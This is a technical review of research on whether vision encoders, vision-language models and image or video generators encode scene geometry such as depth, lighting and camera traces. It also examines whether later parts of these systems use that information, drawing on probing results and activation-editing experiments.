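A vision-language model consists of a vision encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2, a language model, and a small network called the projector, which converts the encoder's patch features into a form the language model accepts. A researcher can probe the encoder for depth, then ask the whole model about depth in words. If the probe succeeds and the answer is wrong, the encoder held depth information that the rest of the model did not use.

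Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, made this comparison for DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a transformer trained to classify ImageNet. They used existing models, each of which joins one of these encoders to the same language model, Vicuna. The makers of these models had trained only the projector. Fu and colleagues scored each encoder and each complete model on six tasks:

- **Depth order:** decide which of two boxed objects is closer. The encoder's readout is a dense probe trained on NYUv2, whose predicted depths are averaged within each box.
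- **Three kinds of matching:** find which of four lettered points in one picture matches a marked point in another. Low-level matching uses two pictures of the same scene, semantic correspondence uses the same part of two similar objects, and affordance uses parts with the same function, such as handles. The readout picks the point with the most similar patch features.
- **Art style:** decide which of two paintings matches the style of a third. The readout compares overall statistics of the features.
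- **Odd one out:** find the picture that shows a different object from the others. The readout compares each picture's summary features.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four encoders. The last column shows the models' accuracy when the picture was blank.

| Task | Encoder readout | Model's answer | Answer with blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth order | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
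| Low-level matching | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Semantic correspondence | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Affordance | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Art style | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Odd one out | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |

On the matching tasks and the odd-one-out task, giving the models the picture made almost no difference to their answers. The models also tended to choose certain letters whatever the picture showed. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it was not the best on any of them. Ranking encoders by the answers of the models built on them can therefore be misleading.

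The readouts had help that the language model did not. The depth probe was trained on measured depths. The matching readout needed no training, but the researchers gave it the points' locations and set it up to compare them, whereas the full model had to find small letters in two pictures and infer the task. Vicuna's weights had also never been adjusted to pictures, but this can't fully explain the drop, because InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose parts were trained together, showed similar drops.

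Fu and colleagues tested three possible sources of the failure. They repeated the matching and art-style readouts after the projector and inside the language model to see whether the features degrade on the way, and the scores mostly held up until the last layer. They then trained up to ten extra input vectors on 1,000 examples of each task to see whether the wording of the question was at fault, but this helped little. They also finetuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, with the same number of trainable weights and 5,000 examples each. Finetuning the language model helped most on most tasks, and it increased the model's attention to the marked points. They conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to use the features it receives.

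### Newer models

Fu and colleagues' models are now old, and the strongest current ones do much better, but they still sometimes answer from the flat picture. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) pairs rendered images of simple coloured shapes on a grey floor with true or false statements about them. A shortcut based on the flat picture gives the right answer for exactly half the statements. In one image, a cube appears 132 pixels wide and the gap between two other objects only 60, but the cube is much nearer the camera. Measured on the floor, the gap is 1.85 units wide and the cube 1.12, so the cube would fit through. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not.

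At low reasoning effort, these three models were right 76–86% of the time. On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% when the shortcut gave the right answer and 61.0% when it gave the wrong one. All three models scored 99–100% when given the objects' floor coordinates and a definition of each relation, so they can reason about a layout but have difficulty getting it from the picture. More reasoning narrowed but did not close the gap on the "would it fit" questions for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

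Outsiders can't probe these three models, so it is unclear whether their features contain the correct layout. Dan probed two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. A linear probe read each object's floor position from the language model's internal states about as well as a readout could from exact pixel measurements. Yet when the models drew the scene from above, their maps kept only 25% and 31% of the true ratio of depth to width. The models seem to encode depth without using it, but the probe might have found only where each object touches the floor in the picture. On a flat floor, that point determines the object's position once the camera is known, so the probe could have done the conversion itself. In that case, the models lacked the conversion too.

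Zou and Marttinen's results on rendered scenes are harder to explain this way, because neither size nor vertical position predicted depth in the scenes used to train their probe. They also probed the state from which the model produces its answer. On rendered scenes, a probe could predict the letter of the correct option from this state with up to 91.3% accuracy in Qwen, so information about the correct option does reach it. They corrected many of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers by strengthening the depth signal inside the network, but the same edit barely helped Gemma-4-12B.

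### Geometry inside the language model

Studies that track geometric information through the language model's layers seem to conflict. Zou and Marttinen could read the depth order of two objects in rendered scenes from every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B with over 97% accuracy. But *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* reports that the error of a linear depth probe on Qwen3-VL grew twelvefold between the first layer and the last. Shkolnikov found that a linear probe's R² for finger-joint angles in Gemma 3 fell from 0.505 at the first layer to 0.181 at the last.

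The results may differ because the tests require different levels of precision, as with CLIP, which orders regions well but estimates distances badly. The information may also change form. In *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026), a nonlinear probe on the last layer was as accurate as the linear probe on the first, so the depth information was still there, but a linear probe could no longer read it. This is consistent with a gradual shift in the language model from representing the picture to choosing words. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in LLaVA-OneVision, whose internal features got better at outlining objects over the first two thirds of the layers and then quickly got worse.

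Liu, Kamath and colleagues also report that on 33.3% of a set of art-style questions, the right information was present inside the model but missing from its answer. A similar figure could arise by chance. In Fu and colleagues' art-style test, a readout is right 73% of the time and the model's answers are right 51% of the time. If the two were unrelated, the readout would be right and the answer wrong on about 36% of questions. So 33.3% is roughly what one would expect if the answers did not depend on the picture, and it doesn't mean that the model came close to the right answer on those questions.

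Models can also have trouble putting a continuous quantity into words. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested vision-language models on the slant of textured surfaces. The features entering the language model varied smoothly with the true slant, but the written answers clustered around a few values.

The encoder can also be the weak point. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) probed GR00T, a model that controls robots, and concluded that depth information was already lost by the end of its vision encoder. However, the probe found more depth information at the output of the language model, which receives the image only through that encoder. Some of the depth information must therefore have been present in the encoder's output in a form that a linear probe could not read. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026)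 reports that changing the encoder's training objective in versions of LLaVA improved spatial reasoning but did not fix it. The encoder and the rest of the model probably both contribute to the failures, in proportions that depend on the model and the task.

### Connecting information or teaching the task

If an encoder already encodes the answer, a little training should be enough for the model to state it in words. Shkolnikov tested this by asking for the average bend of each finger in photographs of hands. The table gives the average error and, where available, the R².

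| Readout | Error (degrees) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, direct question | 39.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, three examples in the prompt | 20.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, finetuned to answer in text | 7.5 | 0.299 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, linear probe | 7.3 | 0.435 |
| Gemma 3, finetuned to answer in text | 6.5 | 0.400 |
| Gemma 3, linear probe | 6.6 | 0.505 |
| SigLIP 2, linear probe | 6.1 | 0.559 |

The headline comparison is between an average error of 6.1 degrees for a probe and 20.0 for text, but the two figures come from different models. Within Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the probe's error is 7.3 degrees and the text error is 20.0. Finetuning used 2,000 labelled photographs and LoRA, the method that Du and colleagues applied to Stable Diffusion. Afterwards, both models' written answers had about the same average error as their linear probes.

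The gap before finetuning, between the prompted model's error of 20.0 degrees and the probe's 6.5, is less informative than it looks, because guessing without the image could do better than the prompted model. The true angles have a standard deviation of 13 to 16 degrees for four of the fingers and about 5 for the thumb. If they are roughly normally distributed, always answering with each finger's average would give an error of about 10 degrees. The prompted model's answers evidently didn't reflect the typical angles in this dataset, which the probe had learned from 6,400 labelled photographs. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised its error to 139 degrees, and many of its answers were angles that no finger can reach. About 10 degrees of the 13.5-degree gap could therefore come from learning the usual range of answers, without using the image.

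R² is a better measure here because a model that always gives the average answer scores zero. By that measure, finetuning taught the models to use the picture, but Gemma 3 reached only 79% of its probe's score and Qwen2.5-VL-3B only 69%. A few large mistakes account for much of the shortfall. About 6% of the finetuned Gemma's answers were off by more than 20 degrees.

The type of encoder mattered little for this task. CLIP's R² was 0.551 and DINOv3's was 0.556, although CLIP is far worse at dense depth. The hand task requires only five numbers per picture, so it doesn't need the precise outlines that CLIP's depth maps lack. DINOv3 did better on another pose task, predicting the direction of a person's gaze, where it scored 0.787 and CLIP scored 0.557.

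Shkolnikov concludes that finetuning connected existing information to the text output. The small amount of training supports this, as does the finding that neither finetuned model exceeded its own probe's R². But finetuning also changed the features, raising a probe's R² at the last layer of Gemma 3 from 0.181 to 0.283. Shkolnikov describes this as preserving geometry that the original model loses before the last layer, though the added weights could also have learned to compute some of it.

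Testing the finetuned model on a different task helps to separate these explanations. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B to match random squiggles between two pictures, using 1,000 pairs. Its accuracy on new squiggles of the same complexity rose from 29% to 99%. Accuracy also rose from 34% to 99% on small mazes, which look nothing like squiggles and were not in the training data. The model improved by 16 points at matching faces and by 10.7 points at matching parts of real objects. A thousand pairs of squiggles can't teach a network what distinguishes two faces, so its features must already have contained some of that information, and the network learned from the training how to compare two marked places.

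Shahgir and colleagues' other experiments suggest why it hadn't learned this before. They split the labelled points in SPair-71k into those with a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, and those without one, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. For named points, Qwen3-VL-8B's best written answers (65.3%) came close to a direct readout of its features (68.6%). For unnamed points, the answers reached only 47.9%, while the readout reached 61.6%. Apparently the model turns each point into a word and compares the words, which fails when a point has no name. Teaching Qwen3-VL-2B made-up names for the squiggles also raised its matching accuracy, from 29% to between 63% and 86% depending on the kind of name.

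Most depths and joint angles have no everyday names, which may be part of why models report them badly. The equivalent of the maze test would be to finetune a model to report finger angles and then ask it for the slant of a table or the angle of a head. Improvement on those questions would be good evidence that finetuning had given the model a general way to turn geometry into text.

### Camera traces that affect recognition

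Features can also affect a result when they should be irrelevant. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues tested 47 encoders for traces of how a picture was taken and processed (*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, 2025). On ImageNet photographs, linear classifiers on image-text encoders such as CLIP could identify the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy in the best cases, though these differences are often invisible to people. Self-supervised encoders generally showed the weakest traces of processing.

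Camera type is harder to test because people photograph different things with different cameras, so Ramos and colleagues blanked out the central 95% of each picture, which left too little to recognise the subject. Classifiers on every image-text encoder still identified the camera's maker more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine makers.

To see whether the traces matter, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to use similarity to find the other photograph of the same subject in a set. Every encoder did worse when the wrong photographs came from the same type of camera as the given one. Some encoders that were otherwise nearly perfect fell below 85%, because they rated a different subject taken with the same type of camera as more similar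 than the same subject taken with the other type.

Compression had a similar effect on recognition. The researchers labelled each test picture by a vote among the most similar training pictures. Accuracy fell when the training pictures of the right class had a different compression level from the test picture and all the other training pictures had the same level as the test picture. This arrangement was deliberately extreme, and when the levels were assigned at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal.

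Image-text training may leave these traces because it seldom alters its pictures, whereas self-supervised training changes their colours and crops so heavily that recording such details does little to help the network. Ramos and colleagues trained an image-text model with and without such changes and found that the changes weakened the traces, which supports this explanation.

The camera traces influenced these results because similarity search compares all the features at once, so anything that makes up enough of them affects which pictures match, even if it is irrelevant. A classifier trained on varied compression levels could learn not to rely on them. By contrast, the language models in the previous experiments did not use relevant geometry until they were trained to. Whether an encoded factor affects the output depends on the part of the system that takes the encoder's features as input,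 which a probe of the encoder doesn't examine.

Some camera traces are useful for geometry. An object's size in a picture gives its distance only if the focal length is known, and Shkolnikov's linear probes predict the focal length of the hand photographs with an R² between 0.81 and 0.94.

### Generated pictures with the wrong geometry

An image generator's pictures might be a fairer test of whether it uses the geometry in its features, because it has no question to misunderstand. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) examined pictures from four generators, including Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky 3, in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* They first trained a network on the pixels to tell real pictures from generated ones, then kept only the pictures that it misclassified or classified with low confidence. This removed pictures with obvious flaws in texture or colour.

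Three further classifiers labelled these difficult pictures as real or generated without access to the pixels. One received only the straight lines detected in the picture, another the estimated direction of view at each point, and the third the outlines of objects and their shadows. Their ROC AUC scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, so the geometry of the generated pictures differed reliably from that of real ones. Sarkar and colleagues show examples in which parallel edges don't meet at a single vanishing point, and shadows that imply different positions for the light.

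The scores don't establish that the geometry was wrong. A generator that tended to show rooms straight on would produce an unusual pattern of lines even if its perspective were perfect. Generating the pictures from captions of the real ones reduces differences in content but doesn't remove differences in composition. Measuring how far the lines in each picture miss a common vanishing point would test the geometry more directly.

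These results describe generators from three years ago. Giroux and colleagues' test with inserted spheres suggests that most newer generators get the direction of the light roughly right, but it does not cover vanishing points.

Even the early errors don't show that the generators failed to use the geometry they encoded, because it may have been too coarse. Horizontal lines at an angle θ to the camera's direction of view meet at a distance f tan θ from the centre of the picture. With a focal length f of 500 pixels and an angle of 45 degrees, they meet 500 pixels from the centre, but an error of five degrees can move that point to 596 pixels. If two parallel edges of a table disagreed by that much, anyone who extended them with a ruler would see the mistake. The best readout of surface normals that Du and colleagues obtained from Stable Diffusion was off by 20 degrees on average. A factor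 can therefore be decodable by the usual standards and still be far too imprecise to keep a picture's perspective consistent.

One way to help tell these cases apart would be to compare each generated picture with the layout decoded from the features that produced it. If the decoded walls were square and the drawn walls were not, the generator's later layers would have failed to use the layout. If both had the same fault, the picture would be following the features, and the error would already be in what the generator had encoded.

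## Editing the encoded factor and watching the output

A decoded layout can match the finished picture because the picture depends on that layout, or because both depend on something else in the network. Editing the encoded layout can distinguish these cases if the prompt and starting noise stay the same.

### The smallest edit

Suppose a linear probe reads depth from the features h of one patch as w · h. Adding a change δ to the features adds w · δ to the reading. Any part of δ at right angles to w makes the edit larger without affecting the reading, so the smallest edit that reaches a target lies entirely along w:

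h′ = h + (target − reading) w / |w|²

Let w = (3, 4) and h = (1, 1), with no constant. The probe reads 3 + 4 = 7. To raise the reading to 12, we add (5/25)w = (0.6, 0.8) to h. The new features are h′ = (1.6, 1.8), and the probe reads 4.8 + 7.2 = 12.

The formula guarantees that the probe's reading changes, but the model's output may not. Suppose the next layer uses only the combination 4h₁ − 3h₂. This equals 1 before the edit and 6.4 − 5.4 = 1 after it, so the rest of the network receives the same input even though the probe's depth reading has gone from 7 to 12.

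*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found the directions that most influence later computation and restricted linear probes to them. The probes' median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and edits based on the restricted probes steered the model much better, especially in early and middle layers. The unrestricted probes had evidently gained a little accuracy from features that the model hardly uses.

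### Shifting a depth map inside Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, edited depth inside a version of Stable Diffusion that had been trained without depth maps. They generated 1,000 pictures, using 15 denoising steps for each, and discarded any that were offensive or distorted, lacked depth (such as comic art), or had no identifiable foreground object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 for training and 371 for testing. MiDaS supplied the depth labels, and TRACER, a network that outlines the most eye-catching object in a picture, supplied the foreground labels, so the scores measure agreement with those two networks.

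The researchers then trained separate linear probes on each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps. The table gives the error in relative depth and the overlap between the predicted and labelled foreground. Overlap is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so it equals 1 when the two regions are identical. The autoencoder is the part of Stable Diffusion that compresses images and reconstructs them.

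| Features read | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 | Overlap, step 5 | Overlap, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Denoising network with random weights, best layer | – | 0.95 | – | 0.30 |

Depth becomes readable early in denoising. The probes could outline the foreground object by the second step, when the picture still looks like noise to a person. In one example, a probe recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS failed on the partly denoised picture until step 11. This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on features from noisy stages, while MiDaS was trained on clean images. The autoencoder is a fairer comparison because it had its own trained probes, and they recovered almost nothing at step 5. However, the denoising network also receives the prompt, and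 the words "hotel room" give some information about the layout.

To make an edit, Chen and colleagues shifted the depth map of a 512-pixel-wide test picture 90 to 120 pixels sideways and a similar distance up or down. They froze the probe and used gradients to adjust the features until the probe's output matched the shifted map, then let the network continue from the altered features. They did this in all 16 layers during the first three steps. For the foreground edits, they shifted the object's outline in the same way and altered only the layers in the second half of the network, during the first five steps. Five random shifts of each test picture gave 1,855 edits of each kind.

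MiDaS and TRACER then measured the new pictures. The median depth error relative to the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures. The median foreground overlap was 0.69, compared with 0.46. Chen and colleagues conclude that both representations play a causal role in producing the picture.

### Turning a dial or inserting a layout

The edited pictures were compared only with the unedited one, so the result shows that the edits had an effect, but not that the effect depended on the probe's direction. Edits of the same size in random directions would have tested that. Still, random edits would rarely move an object to the requested place, so the probe-based edits must have steered the layout.

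It is less clear that the edit steered depth. Sliding a map across the picture changes where things appear but not how far away they are. The edit would have worked even with a feature that only marked where the foreground object was.

The edits also specified the layout in detail. A single control for distance, like the sun control in the architect's program, would take one number, but the shifted map set a value at every location in all 16 layers, or nearly 27,000 values at each step. The network may just have rendered the layout that the edit inserted, without having a distance control of its own.

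The way the researchers adjusted the features adds to this doubt. With a linear probe, ordinary gradient descent changes each location's features only along w, as the smallest edit does. Chen and colleagues instead used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each feature's step separately. For a linear depth probe, Adam moves every feature at a location by about the same amount, however little weight the probe gives it. If the weights are roughly normally distributed, over a third of the edit's squared length lies outside the direction of w, and that part of the edit may cause some of the change in the picture.

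An experiment in the paper's appendix answers part of this objection because it changes distance itself. The researchers copied the main object's depth values to another place in the target map, and the network drew a second object there. As they increased the copy's depth in stages, the new object appeared farther away. It became blurred in two examples and shrank in another.

The shrinking is weak evidence because the researchers had shrunk the distant object in the target map by hand to keep the perspective consistent. The blur is more interesting because a depth map doesn't specify blur. It may reflect depth, since a camera focused on a near object blurs a far one, but a feature for "background" could have had the same effect, since many photographs have blurred backgrounds. The researchers had to prepare each target by hand, so there are only a few examples and no measurements.

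Leaving the copy at full size would not have settled the matter. An object that stays the same size in the picture while its distance doubles must be twice as tall, so a chair of twice the original height would be a correct response. Changing the depth at a few patches in the middle of the object and letting the network determine the outline would be more informative.

### Four tests of a scene variable

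Suppose an edit is meant to move a box one metre tall from 2 metres away to 4. The camera is 1.5 metres above the floor and has a focal length of 500 pixels. By the pinhole formula, the box should shrink from 250 pixels tall to 125, and its base should rise from 375 pixels below the horizon to 188. If the edited quantity is a scene variable, the edit should pass four tests:

- **Graded response:** an edit to 3 metres should make the box 167 pixels tall, with no sudden jump on the way.
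- **Physical consequences:** the box should shrink, pass behind a chair that stands at 3 metres and take its shadow with it, although the edit specifies only distance.
- **Unrelated factors:** the colour of the box, the carpet and the direction of the light should stay the same.
- **Unusual scenes:** the edit should still work if the box hangs from the ceiling or the camera lies on the floor.

The ceiling and floor cases matter because a correlate of distance, such as height in the picture, would mislead there. The consequences of an edit count as evidence only if the network produces them. If the experimenter calculates the new size and draws it into the target, the picture will have the right size whatever the network encodes.

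### Moving objects

*Readout Guidance* (2023) steers Stable Diffusion with small nonlinear networks, called heads, which read properties such as depth or human pose from its frozen features. At each denoising step it compares the head's reading with a target and changes the noise estimate accordingly:

ε̂ = ε(x_t) + s ∇ d(r, f(x_t))

Here x_t is the noisy image, f(x_t) is the head's prediction, r is the target, d is the distance between the prediction and the target, and s is the guidance strength. The method backpropagates the gradient ∇ through the generator to x_t, so it edits the noisy image directly, and the activations change only as a result.

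The strength s sets how closely the picture follows the target, not how far away anything is. When the researchers raised it for a head that compares appearance, the new picture first took on the colours and textures of a reference picture, then the identity and proportions of its subject. Testing for a graded response to depth would require changing r in small steps. The paper shows its depth control only in example pictures, each following a complete depth map, so the sizes and overlaps are again part of the instruction.

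Dragging is a better test of whether the rest of an object changes to match an edit. The user marks a point, such as a tiger's nose, and the place where it should go. In one example, the tiger's whole head turned, although the user hadn't specified where the ears should go. An earlier method that matches Stable Diffusion's raw features only shifted the nose slightly upwards. However, the network head used for dragging had learned from videos which features stay the same as the view changes, so some of the knowledge about rotation may have come from that network head.

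Guidance can also produce cartoonish or unrealistic pictures that still give the requested reading. It follows the gradient toward any change that moves the head's output closer to that reading, and some of those changes don't correspond to a possible scene. The researchers therefore apply guidance mainly in the first half of the denoising steps and let the generator finish most pictures without it.

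*Diffusion Handles* (Pandey, Hold-Geoffroy and colleagues, 2023) edits activations more directly. It uses a depth map of the picture, estimated by a separate network, to place the generator's activations in 3D. It moves or rotates one object's activations, then projects everything back onto the image plane, keeping the nearer surface where two overlap. The generator then makes a new picture while guidance pulls its activations towards the rearranged ones.

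On ten synthetic scenes, the edited object's outline overlapped the correct one by 0.87 (the shared area divided by the total area covered by either outline), compared with 0.59 for a method based on Zero123, a generator trained to show objects from new angles. But a geometric calculation outside the network had already determined the object's new size, position and overlaps with other objects. The generator also received the edited depth map, since it was a version of Stable Diffusion that takes one as input. The high score shows that a network can redraw an object from activations moved to a new position, but it doesn't show whether the network has a variable for the object's distance.

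Pandey and colleagues left the lighting to the generator. They stop the guidance after 38 of the 50 steps because the generator adds details such as contact shadows in the last ones. Pictures with more unguided steps looked more plausible, so the network can produce some effects of an edit that nobody specified.

An edit's consequences are not always physically correct. In one example, the edit moved an unlit vase into strong light, which should brighten the vase and leave the room unchanged. With strong guidance on the background, the vase's lighting changed and the room's stayed the same. With strong guidance on the vase, the vase stayed dark and the room's lighting changed instead. The network adjusts the lighting to make the vase and the room consistent, but the user's guidance settings determine which of them changes.

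Newer editors that take written instructions still have trouble with geometry. In *StitchEdit*, Guo and Xu (2026) collected 150 edits that move objects, change which objects hide others, or change the viewpoint. They scored each result by the correlation between its depth map and a target picture's. Nano-Banana, a closed editor from Google, scored 0.74, and Qwen-Image-Edit, an open one, scored 0.71.

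These scores probably understate what the editors can do. An instruction to bring a chair closer doesn't specify how much closer, so a correct picture can differ from the target. Even Nano-Banana, which made the target pictures, scored only 0.74.

To improve Qwen-Image-Edit, Guo and Xu trained a small set of added weights to output depth maps. They then compared the gradients of these weights for depth and for editing at each of the network's 60 blocks. The two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction in the early blocks and in opposing directions from about block 45 on. Guo and Xu removed the added weights from the late blocks and trained the remaining ones on 10,000 edits, which raised the score to 0.92. Training the added weights in every block equally gave only 0.80.

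The agreement in early blocks suggests that editing and depth estimation use the same information about layout. The agreement could also arise because both tasks require the network to copy the outlines of the source picture. The score of 0.92 is also biased, because the depth model from the first stage of training produced the target depth maps. Changing the encoded depth in an early block, without retraining, would show more directly whether the editor uses it.

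### Changing the light

Light is a good factor for these tests because a single lamp affects the whole picture. In *StyLitGAN*, Bhattad and Forsyth (2022) searched StyleGAN for offsets d such that G(w + d) shows the same room as G(w) under different light. StyleGAN is also the generator in which a fixed offset can turn a picture into a map of its depth or albedo. The search used 2,000 generated pictures and an outside method that splits a picture into albedo and shading, rewarding offsets that changed the shading and penalising those that changed the albedo. From 108 usable candidates, they kept 16 that gave varied lighting with little change in albedo.

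The same offset has a similar effect in different rooms. One offset tends to switch on the bedside lamps, and another brightens the light from the window. The new pictures include soft shadows and light reflected between surfaces, which the search did not specify individually. Scaling an offset changes the light smoothly. These results suggest a graded response with physical consequences, although the evidence is mostly pictures.

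Albedo stayed nearly the same partly because the search selected for it. The result therefore shows that StyleGAN has some directions that change light alone, not that its light is separate from everything else. The room's geometry also shifted slightly. Some offsets combine several physical changes. As Bhattad and Forsyth scale up one of them, the daylight fades and the bedside lamp comes on. These are separate events in a real room, but they often happen together, and the generator may have learned them as a pair. Bhattad and Forsyth's method also can't produce a requested light, such as a lamp 30 degrees to the left.

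The evidence on unusual scenes is ambiguous. Adding relit bedrooms raised StyleGAN's FID from 5.0 to 14.2. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones. Bhattad and Forsyth take the increase as evidence that the method produces realistic lighting that the original generator did not. But FID would also rise if the pictures were simply worse, so the increase alone can't show that the new lighting is realistic.

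*Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024) gives a clearer example of a lighting variable, in a network trained for the purpose. The training set has 985 indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights. From one photograph the network computes features F that describe the scene. From another, it computes a short code L that describes the light, and it combines the two:

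F̃ = F × (1 + α tanh(m(L)))

The function m is a small network that fits the code to the features. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1 and α is 0.005, the code can change any feature by at most half a per cent. This makes it hard for the code to carry objects from the second photograph into the first. The relit pictures had an error of 0.297 with this limit and 0.471 without it, which is worse than the 0.384 from leaving the photograph unchanged.

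This network does well on all four tests. Blending two lighting codes moves the light gradually across the room. Reflections in a chrome ball change with the light while the reflected room keeps its layout. The network also turned on the lamps in generated bedrooms, although its training data included no bedrooms and no labels for lamps.

To check that light and albedo are separate, the researchers set α to zero, which removes the lighting code and leaves an image that resembles albedo. They compared this image with people's judgments of which of two surface points is lighter. The weighted disagreement rate was 29.0%, compared with 22.6% for Intrinsic Diffusion, a model trained on rendered albedo maps. After the researchers tuned the decision threshold and smoothed out small colour variations, the rate was 15.8%, compared with 17.1% for Intrinsic Diffusion. The network therefore separates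 light from albedo imperfectly, and it did better than Intrinsic Diffusion only after this processing. Because it was trained on pairs of photographs that differed only in lighting, the result illustrates what a lighting variable looks like but is not evidence that general pretraining produces one.

Studies have begun to find where general-purpose diffusion models represent lighting. *PractiLight* (2025) reconstructs two pictures that differ only in their lighting and copies activations from the second reconstruction into the first. If a layer represents lighting separately, the result should resemble the second picture without being damaged. The experiments suggest editing from the early denoising steps to about the midpoint, because later lighting changes have little effect and may damage the picture. This fits the usual order of denoising, in which broad patterns such as shading appear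 before fine texture.

*LGTM* (2026) uses an even simpler control. Stable Diffusion's compressed picture has four channels, and changing one of them in the initial noise controls where the light falls. This channel may just carry brightness, rather than represent lighting. If the edit brightens the left side of the noise, the generator could draw either a window or a white wall there. One could distinguish these cases by checking whether the shadows of objects in the middle of the room shift to the right.

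### Asking what would happen if something moved

Counterfactual world modelling changes the model's input instead of searching for an internal direction. In *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pairs of video frames. The network received the whole first frame and about 1% of the patches from the second, and had to fill in the rest. This required it to infer from those few patches how the objects had moved.

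A user can then control the prediction through these few patches. If the user copies a patch from a car to a place slightly farther right in the second frame, the network tends to move the whole car. *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) compared such predictions with those of VideoMAE, a video version of MAE, and attributes the plausibility of its own predictions to the uneven masking of the two frames.

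Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, use a larger model of this kind to measure depth without a depth probe. They give the model a photograph and a sideways camera movement, and it generates the new view. A separate network, SEA-RAFT, then measures how far each point has shifted in the image. With a focal length of 500 pixels and a camera movement of 10 centimetres, a point 2 metres away shifts by 25 pixels and a point 5 metres away by 10. Dividing the camera's movement by the shift gives relative depth.

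Moving the camera directly tests whether the model can produce the consequences of an edit, because the instruction mentions only the camera and the model has to produce a different shift for every point. Kotar and colleagues show that the geometry stays consistent for both small and large movements, as a graded response requires. They also outline objects by moving one patch and seeing what moves with it. Unlikely movements, such as lifting a car straight up, work particularly well, so the model doesn't need to have seen the exact event.

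The model is less reliable at leaving unrelated parts of the scene unchanged. When prompted to move the camera, it sometimes also moves people or animals, as might happen in a real video. Kotar and colleagues average the depth estimates over several generated views to reduce this error.

Editing the input shows how the whole model responds but not which internal quantity produces the response. The model might compute each point's depth and then its shift, or it might have learned how different kinds of surface usually move when a camera moves. Kotar and colleagues make depth explicit by converting the extracted depth maps into tokens and continuing to train the model with these tokens as both inputs and outputs. A user can then set the model's depth variable, but only because the researchers added it through this training.

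The latest model in this line, *Ψ-0.6* (2026), takes written instructions to move an object. It predicts the motion, draws the resulting frame and answers a question about it. On *FlowBench* (2026), a set of spatial questions about imagined movements, it predicts the instructed motion better than specialised models.

### When one direction is not enough

Work on video models suggests that the smallest edit along a single direction in activation space will often fail. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that an object's direction of motion is spread over tens of nearly perpendicular components, and that steering it requires changing dozens of dimensions. Suppose 40 components each encode the object's motion direction and later layers average them. If a probe reads only one component, an edit based on that probe would change its reading completely but move the average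 by only a fortieth of the intended amount.

A code spread across many components can still represent a scene variable if changing them all together changes the scene correctly. The paper also reports a result that is harder to reconcile with a general physics engine. The components that encode an object's direction hardly overlap with those that distinguish possible from impossible events. They would overlap more if the network used one description of motion for both.

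Probing alone still gives impressive results for video generators. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) shows that probes can precisely recover the strength of gravity from the activations of three video generators, although the generators' input doesn't reveal it even when it has no noise. But *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) finds that activations can reveal whether a video is physically plausible even in generators whose own videos break the same physical laws. These generators encode the information but don't use it well enough to prevent the errors.

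Recent methods for steering image generators could help test such cases. *SHIFT* (2026) edits Flux.1, an image generator built from transformer blocks. It averages the activations for prompts that contain a concept and subtracts the average for similar prompts without it. Adding this difference to the activations in 19 blocks strengthens the concept, and subtracting it removes the concept. A single number sets the strength of the edit. The same procedure would work for a physical factor if the prompts or pictures in each pair differed only in that factor, such as whether the sun is on the left or the right. Researchers could then apply the four tests to the result, first checking whether half the strength puts the sun in the middle.

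### Encoders that output no picture

DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP are harder to test because they output features rather than images. An experimenter can edit the encoded depth of a chair in DINOv2's last layer, but can only see the result through a readout. If that readout is the same probe used to make the edit, its reading is certain to change, so the test is uninformative.

One solution is to edit an early or middle layer and let the rest of the network run. Probes trained separately on the last layer can then show whether other factors have changed to match, such as the chair's real size or which objects it hides. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) takes a similar approach, editing internal features of VideoMAE that earlier work had only probed. Another solution is to attach a system that uses the features. Zou and Marttinen did this with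 a vision-language model, strengthening its internal depth signal and correcting many of its answers.

One can also test how much a readout depends on particular features. For example, one could switch off the shadow concepts that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 and measure how much the depth estimate worsens. This would show what the depth readout relies on, but not whether DINOv2's own later layers use depth.

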